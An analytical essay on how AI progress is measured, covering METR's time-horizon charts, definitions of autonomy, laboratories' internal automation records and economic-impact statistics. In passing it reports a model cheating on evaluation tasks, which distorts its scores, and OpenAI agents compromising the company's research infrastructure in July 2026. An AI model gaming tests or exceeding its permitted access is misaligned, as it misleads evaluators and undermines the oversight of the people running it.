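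The assumed curve also affects the result. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. The model had failed every task that takes two to four hours, and one smooth curve had to fit both results.

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry (2026) shows that improving a model's results can lower its estimated 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures force a shallower fit, which reaches 50% at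 a longer task length. Removing the failures allowed a steeper curve.

METR corrected a similar mistake of its own in March 2026. Its program penalized steep slopes too strongly, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

Barry also examined errors in the human task times. He estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors probably cancel out in the middle of the range but not at the top. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose recorded times are too high, so horizons near the top are probably too long. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to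 zero noise.

| How Barry calculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |
| Doing both | 5 h 20 min |

The public tasks matter mainly because of RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. The improvement could mean that Opus 4.6 had trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not, and METR's simple checks found no evidence of memorisation. Barry thinks the model is simply good at this kind of task. If so, the standard figure is legitimate, and the lower one shows how much five tasks can change the horizon.

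Barry regards the noise correction as very uncertain, and most of his alternatives give estimates within the published interval. But most are also below METR's headline estimate, so a forecaster who wants one number for a recent model should probably choose a lower one.

How cheating is scored can affect the estimate more than all of these choices. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is over 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. The two higher estimates are also well beyond the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend on extrapolating the fitted curve.

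### The tasks and the people METR timed

Nathan Witkin criticises METR's choice of tasks and of baseliners, the people whose times define the scale. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, he says researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if the tasks resemble knowledge work and the baseliners' times resemble those of knowledge workers.

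METR concedes much of this about its tasks. Kwa says they are better defined and less messy than real work and require little knowledge of context, such as the rest of a company's code. He also sees a possible selection bias, because METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories use in training, which Kwa says is hard.

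METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but they are new to the particular problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer with little context two hours. Someone who already knows the code would be faster, perhaps up to ten times faster according to an estimate that Ramez Naam (2026) cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At that speed, a two-hour task would take 12 minutes. The tasks a model can take over from a company's experienced staff are therefore likely to be much shorter, measured by the time those staff would need, than the published horizon suggests.

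Other choices make the tasks look too short. METR ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The known errors go in both directions, and nobody has shown that they cancel out. METR mainly answers criticism of the human completion times by arguing that the rate of growth matters more than any single horizon.

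### Why the slope is firmer than the points

On a logarithmic axis, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is half as long, but the horizon still doubles just as often. METR's tasks also vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that depends somewhat on length has a limited effect on the line's shape. Kwa says the result is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

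ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the end of the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the date at which models reach a given horizon would move by about five months.

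Errors that grow with task length can distort the slope. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, not measurements. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If the 16-hour tasks would really take people 8 hours and the one-hour tasks are correct, there were only three doublings, one every four months. An error like this could make progress in 2025 look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler suggests the opposite could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Their times would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster than measured. Nobody outside METR can test this without more data.

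Kwa still holds that time horizons double every six to seven months over the long run. He also notes that they rose about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. Whether the points from those nine months lie on a steeper exponential or some other curve is a separate question from how METR measured them.

### Ten times longer, but how much harder?

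A forecaster can read the chart as a record of capability only if equal multiples of human time represent equal gains. METR assumes this by fitting a curve in which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They kept the idea that longer tasks are harder, but estimated from the data how much harder they are at each length. In their more elaborate fit, an item response model, each task has its own difficulty, which depends on how long it takes humans, its task family and a random part. Difficulty for AI, plotted against human time on a logarithmic axis, is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

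In that stretch, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for a model. On METR's assumption, with the slope of 0.6 from the worked example, a model with a three-minute horizon should complete only 12% of 30-minute tasks. If those tasks are barely harder than three-minute ones, it completes nearly half of them. A small improvement can then move the task length at which it succeeds half the time most of the way from three minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten and look the same on the chart.

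To test their fits, they left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted how models would do on the families left out. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating honest probabilities. For comparison, they used a version of METR's method with one slope for all models, which Barry had found to predict better than separate slopes. Both new fits had better average scores than this baseline on all 12 measures.

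The gain comes largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. So the flat stretch changes our view of progress in that era more than the latest horizons. It also matters for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty depends on length for tasks that take weeks. Horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models if there is another flat stretch there, or stall while the models keep improving if there is a steep one.

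### Human time and difficulty

Gregory Lewis suggests a more general explanation for the exponential, which is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will show exponential growth in human hours, and the shape of the chart depends partly on how much longer people take on harder tasks.

A person who opens a combination lock by trying every combination needs ten times as long for each extra digit. If a machine could open locks with one more digit each year, its ability would grow by a constant amount measured in digits and tenfold a year measured in the hours a person would need. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures the machine's intelligence.

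Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this reading well. Their model also gives each AI an ability score in log-odds, with no reference to time. When rescaled to fit METR's logarithmic chart, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may be estimating this ability by accident. The ability rises roughly linearly, and the trend becomes exponential when converted to minutes. Naam cites a similar rule of thumb for the ECI, that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This supports Lewis's view that the two charts show essentially the same thing.

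Log-odds are a convention too, so the straight line isn't necessarily the true picture. Human time is also useful outside the test, because employers pay for it. A model that can replace a day's work is worth more than one that can replace an hour's, regardless of which task is harder. This is a reason to prefer hours when estimating how much labour AI could save, but not when estimating how fast the underlying ability is growing.

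METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, and suggests that AI agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. If a model had a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate would halve with every additional horizon's length of work, and halving its error rate would double its horizon. Hours of human work would then be a natural unit for measuring reliability.

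The data don't closely fit a constant error rate, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that would be nearly four hours, but METR's method gave a little over one. Success falls more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would predict. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a good deal in difficulty for a model, so it fails some short ones and passes some long ones. Task length is a good predictor of success on METR's tasks, but it is a proxy for several things that make a task hard.

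### Horizons in other kinds of work

If task length were the main limit on AI, time horizons should be similar in every field. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Kwa and Cheng (2025) applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Kwa and Cheng warn that any single result is noisy, and their data were less detailed than METR's own.

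In mid-2025, horizons for software, mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, which Kwa attributes partly to poor perception. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is 1 to 2.5 minutes. That gap is five to seven doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. To illustrate the gap, Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

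These results are better evidence for the rate of growth than for any single horizon. Horizons were rising in most of the fields, but a time horizon is only meaningful for a particular field, and in some fields the method doesn't work. On video understanding, human time was only weakly related to whether the models succeeded, so a fitted 50% point would have meant little. There was a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success. Price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. Mertens and colleagues later found a weak relation between human time and model success on a broad range of labour-market tasks.

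Real work at the laboratories also looks harder than the benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Naam calculates 80% horizons of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### The November 2026 update

By mid-2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. METR published its next version on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

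Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These address the most obvious weakness of Time Horizon 1.1, which had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models. But they make errors in task lengths matter more, because timing people on very long tasks is expensive and METR had to estimate how long the added tasks would take. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, they will distort the newest models' results and bend the trend line, as Cunningham feared for 2025.

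METR also tested work that depends on judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. One explanation for the shortfall is that developers find reinforcement learning harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

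Grading an argument probably doesn't take a person long, so task length can't be what holds models back there. A forecaster who extends the 3.6-month trend is predicting the length of checkable tasks that models will be able to finish. To predict when models could decide which research is worth doing, the forecaster would need a series of results on judgment, which METR has only begun to collect.

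## Measures of autonomy and laboratories' internal records

Many people read METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy. "Autonomy" on a chart's axis can mean at least four things: how long a system runs before a person has to intervene, how long a task it can finish unaided (measured by the time a person would need), what share of an organisation's work it leads, and how much its operators let it do without asking.

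A research team might have two AI agents. One watches a training run for three days and restarts it after crashes, a job that would take an engineer about 20 minutes of checking in total. The other takes 15 minutes to write a program that would take an engineer eight hours, but it can't add the program to the company's code without approval.

| | Monitoring agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running time without intervention | 3 days | 15 minutes |
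| Human time for the task | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Share of the team's work it leads | 1% | 20% |
| Permission | restarts runs by itself | needs approval for each change |

The monitoring agent is 288 times as autonomous as the coding agent if autonomy is measured by running time, but the coding agent is 24 times as autonomous if it is measured by task length.

Even the laboratories confuse how long a task takes people with how long a model can run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but METR's figure was the time people need for the tasks.

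What models are permitted to do can also change suddenly while their ability stays the same. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which models ran during training, then restored it with many more restrictions. A chart of how much models were permitted to do would have dropped that week, though the models were just as capable.

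### Numbered levels

Level schemes are meant to put autonomy on one scale. The best-known precedent is the driving-automation levels published in 2014 by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At Level 4 it needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

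SAE's levels of driving automation rank cars by how much responsibility the human keeps, not by how well the car drives. A robotaxi confined to one city is at Level 4, while a Level 2 car may steer itself on motorways across a continent. SAE noted that the levels do not imply the order in which cars would reach the market.

In their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI performance by comparison with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. They rated autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and argued that greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang defined five levels by the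 user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as the designers' choice, so the same model can appear at different levels in different products.

The numbers on such ladders are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. On the performance ladder, the step from Competent to Expert is 40 percentiles and the step from Expert to Virtuoso is 9, so the first step looks more than four times as large as the second. But if we count how many people the system beats for each person who beats it, the three levels are 1, 9 and 99, and the second step is about 11 times as large as the first.

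A forecaster cannot meaningfully extrapolate a straight line through numbered levels, because its slope depends on how the designers divided the levels. Suppose AI has climbed one level every two years. Extrapolation would predict the next level in two years, but if the designers had split that level in two, it would predict the upper half in four. Levels are more useful as thresholds, because a forecaster can predict that a system will meet the written definition of Level 4 by a given date, and others can check whether it did.

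### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's research automation index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August.

A share has a true zero, so one share can meaningfully be called 26 times another, while a level cannot. The share also depends on how the work is counted. If Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 that would each take eight hours, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 4% of the hours.

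The total number of projects can also grow. Suppose people lead 100 projects in February and the same 100 in August, when Claude also leads 35 new ones that nobody would have started without it. Claude's share rises from zero to 26%, although it has taken over none of the human-led projects. The new projects might still speed up research a great deal, but Claude hasn't automated a quarter of the researchers' jobs.

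Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model that always rated too generously would inflate both figures, so it could hardly produce a rise from under 1% to 26% by itself. A change of rating model between the two dates could distort the rise, as could a model that misjudges who was leading when a person and an agent worked closely together. Human raters could check the ratings on a sample of the same work without knowing its date.

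Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) If the February figure is taken as 1%, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 51% in February 2027, and a line in log-odds reaches 92%. An exponential reaches 676%, which is impossible. The log-odds forecast assumes that the last and hardest parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first.

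### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Staff at Anthropic have given much larger estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR saw these polls during its assessment of Anthropic and gave them little weight. Infobae reports that it did so because staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company. METR (2026), a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, had similarly judged the company's staff survey to be weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

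In a 2025 randomised trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and not on others. As Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* recounts, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The trial shows that people who have just finished a task can be wrong about whether AI sped them up at all. It isn't evidence of whether today's models help, because the tools it tested are long out of date.

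Respondents may also answer a different question from the one a forecaster cares about. In a larger survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When AI makes a task quicker, people do more of it, including work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to use records instead of opinions. It took 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher who did the analysis called them a soft upper bound on the true gain.

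Even if a figure of 12 is accurate for one activity, the whole project may speed up only modestly. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time, AI makes it 12 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of its former time, so it finishes 1.8 times as fast. The whole project could go 12 times as fast only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took no more than a twelfth of the original time.

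This calculation assumes that a project needs fixed amounts of code and everything else. If researchers can replace some of the other work with extra code, for example by running more experiments and thinking less about which to run, the gain is larger. METR (2026) worked through this case with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. If coding took a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output has since grown by a factor *M*, then

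researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

With *β* = 0.5 and *M* = 8, the uplift is 2.83. Other versions of the calculation gave between 2.33 and 2.91. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. If much of the new code is verbose or unimportant, the true figure is lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an earlier, smaller staff estimate. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that the true effect was like having staff work about 1.55 times as fast. None of these estimates is firm, but they are much closer to each other than to 12.

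### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published records of how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier reads each session, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions the classifier could not judge. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months involved at least one human intervention.

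In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible because an intern works under direction. But plotting the intern's "days" next to the horizon for unaided work would mix two meanings of autonomy.

The November update counts tasks that agents completed by themselves. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates vary more by kind of work than by task length.

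| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

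Running time grew much faster than success. Agents ran for a combined 0.5 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in May and 5.7 in October, an elevenfold rise. But 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours, which no single agent can run in a day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Much of the growth in running time could therefore come from running more agents in parallel, without any agent working longer on its own.

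More activity also does not translate into an equally large change in the pace of progress. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch itself estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI warns that tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and, along with computing power, become the bottleneck.

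### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Google published a similar chart with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that the best-known charts are badly wrong about real work. He compares his 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with the horizons he infers from the models' ECI scores, which are about 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

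He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than a hundred. Like other critics of METR's tasks, he complains that benchmarks favour clear-cut work. Lee points out that in real workplaces, tasks depend on other tasks, goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well.

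The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. METR's latest estimate is that horizons on benchmark tasks double every 3.6 months. If real-world horizons grew at the same rate, they would reach today's benchmark level in a year and a half.

We can roughly estimate the real growth rate from OpenAI's published figures. We take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, then draw METR's curve through both success rates.

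| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In seven months, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, a rate of one doubling every five months, while the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, or one doubling every 19 months. They differ because the log-odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 33-fold gap to today's benchmark level would take about two years to close at the first rate and eight years at the second.

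The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far below the bands they come from. October's value is close to Naam's, but he adjusted for other sources of error, so the agreement may be partly luck. On this estimate, he is right that reliable unaided work has improved slowly. But his conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50%, the estimated growth is only somewhat slower than METR's.

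### What could explain the gap

An expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates of human time refer to such experts, the gaps could shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam accepts the tenfold figure but replies that his gaps are larger than that. Nobody timed a person on OpenAI's tasks, so the classifier's estimates could be wrong in either direction.

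Unclear or impossible requests also count against the agents and matter most at high success rates. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible to fulfil. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the log-odds fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon becomes about seven times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.6. Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so his figure for OpenAI is higher than the one from OpenAI's raw data. He finds that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions.

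The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because Naam inferred those horizons from an index rather than measuring them. He gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, taken from METR's chart. That is 15 times OpenAI's October figure, although OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by then.

These explanations can account for a large gap but not a growing one. If experts are always ten times as fast as newcomers, or 15% of requests are always impossible, the horizon is shorter by a constant factor and doubles just as often. An explanation for slower growth has to involve some change in the tasks over time.

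The most likely source of distortion in a laboratory's internal success rates is a change in which tasks researchers delegate to agents. Suppose that in March 30% of the three-hour tasks they delegate are hard and the rest are easy, and that agents succeed on 30% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones. By October, agents succeed on 60% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and researchers trust them more, so 70% of the tasks they delegate are hard. The overall success rate rises from 22.5% to 32%, but it would have risen to 48% if the mix of tasks had stayed the same.

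As researchers learn what agents are good at, the mix of delegated work can also shift towards those tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI's September data lend this some support. Monitoring runs and technical help, where agents do best, were among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work. The true improvement could therefore be faster or slower than the published one, so forecasters can't assume that the mix hides faster progress.

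Some forecasters concede part of the argument. According to Naam, *AI 2027* said that benchmark times and real-world times might differ greatly, and METR has long described its tasks as cleaner than real work. METR's usual defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon, but this does not address Naam's objection, because he disputes the growth rate too.

Agents with a short unaided horizon can still be useful, since researchers can check their work and try again. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. These are opinions and share the weaknesses of the Anthropic polls, but they are what we would expect if agents help a lot under supervision and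 still fail often without it.

To show that real-world progress is slow, Naam would need success rates on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI could save a random sample of its March requests, with the code as it stood, and give them to each new model. Researchers who know the code could do some of the tasks to measure how long they take and how many of the requests anyone can fulfil. If the 80% horizon on that set still doubled only every year and a half, the forecasters would have to explain why their trend fails on the work they most want to predict. If it doubled every four months, harder requests would account for most of the slow growth in the published records, and the forecasters would need to show only that the remaining gap is a constant factor.

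## Measures of economic impact

Laboratories' records show what AI does for their own researchers, but people who ask about AI's economic impact usually want to know what it does for everyone else. "Economic impact" can refer to at least eight quantities with different units.

| Measure | Typical unit | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | dollars a year | an input: what companies spend to build and run AI |
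| Developers' revenue | dollars a year | purchases |
| Price of use | dollars per token or per task | the terms of a purchase |
| Adoption | share of firms or workers | use, whether or not anyone pays for it |
| Time saved | hours per task | an effect on one person's work |
| Output | finished products | an effect on what firms make |
| Employment | jobs | an effect on workers |
| Productivity growth | change in output per hour worked | an effect on the whole economy |

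The measures near the top are easier to count, but those near the bottom matter more to most people. An input can grow for years without any effect, because companies build data centres for customers they may never get.

A real effect can also be hard to detect in productivity statistics. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for certain tasks by 10%, and those tasks make up 20% of all working hours. The economy then needs 2% fewer hours for the same output. If this saving is spread over four years, it adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons.

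### Revenue and investment

AI developers often announce their revenue as an annualized run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows by 10% a month and reaches $1 billion in December. Its run rate is then $12 billion, but it took in only about $7.5 billion during the year. It will take in about $23.5 billion the next year if the growth continues, but may take in less than $12 billion if customers leave. A run rate reflects the current pace of revenue, so a chart should not put one company's run rate next to another's yearly revenue.

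Annualizing one quarter's spending also overstates the past year's total when spending is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion annualized, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If this spending grew steadily at Epoch's estimated rate of fourfold a year, Anthropic spent about $26 billion in the twelve months to September.

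Even for the hardware that the money buys, the growth rate depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity, counted in arithmetic operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

### A reworded question about adoption

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then began asking whether a firm used AI in any business function, and about 18% said yes.

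A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements could answer no to the first question and yes to the second without changing anything it does. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to rise by eight percentage points almost at once, more than it had risen in the previous two years.

Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 would remove the jump, but this assumes that the two kinds of use have always grown at the same rate. Firms may have started with advertisements and only later used AI in production, in which case the true broad figure for 2023 was more than 1.8 times the narrow one. A better way to link the old and new figures would be to ask the same firms both questions for several months.

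Neither question measures how much firms use AI. A company where one employee uses a chatbot counts as an adopter, and so does a company that has rebuilt its whole business around AI agents. The share of adopters can therefore level off while use keeps growing.

### The price of a token and the price of an answer

Prices seem to show the clearest trend. When GPT-3.5 came out in November 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, a model that scored at least as well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $0.07 per million tokens, according to Epoch AI. The price had fallen by a factor of nearly 300 in under two years.

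Epoch calculates price trends by choosing a performance milestone and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

The measured fall in price can depend as much on the choice of test as on the level of performance. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 67% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. Three months later, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% for $3.25 per million tokens. The price of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval had therefore fallen by 91%, but the price of its performance on MMLU had not fallen, because no cheaper model in Epoch's data matched GPT-4's MMLU score until November.

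A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. If the price per token halves but a reasoning model needs four times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. When all models were included, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

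The rate of decline varied widely around this average. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, the cost of achieving scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. But the cost of running the most capable models on the benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore pay far more each year, even though the cost of meeting a fixed need falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress on GPQA Diamond would have been about half as fast if spending per test had stayed constant.

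### The index-number problem

To combine many prices into one trend, someone has to decide how much each price counts. Economists call this the index-number problem, and it arises even when everyone agrees on every price. If a firm buys both short answers and long research jobs, for example, the trend in the prices it pays can depend on how much weight each gets.

| | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Bought in year 1 | Bought in year 2 |
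|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | $1.00 | $0.10 | 90 | 100 |
| Research job | $10.00 | $12.00 | 1 | 60 |

The firm's year 1 purchases cost $100 and would have cost $21 at year 2 prices, a fall of 79%. Its year 2 purchases would have cost $700 at year 1 prices and cost $730 at year 2 prices, a rise of 4%. Both calculations are correct, and economists often take the geometric mean of the two price ratios, which here gives a fall of 53%. The firm's total spending rose from $100 to $730 over the same period.

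New models make this harder because they have no price in the earlier period. If the old model stays at $10 and a much better one arrives at $10, an index that only follows each model's own price records no change. Statisticians can instead estimate what a given level of quality costs, using an equation such as

log(price) = *a* + *b* · capability + month effect

Here *b* is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effect shows how the price of a given capability changes over time. Economists call the resulting price series a hedonic index.

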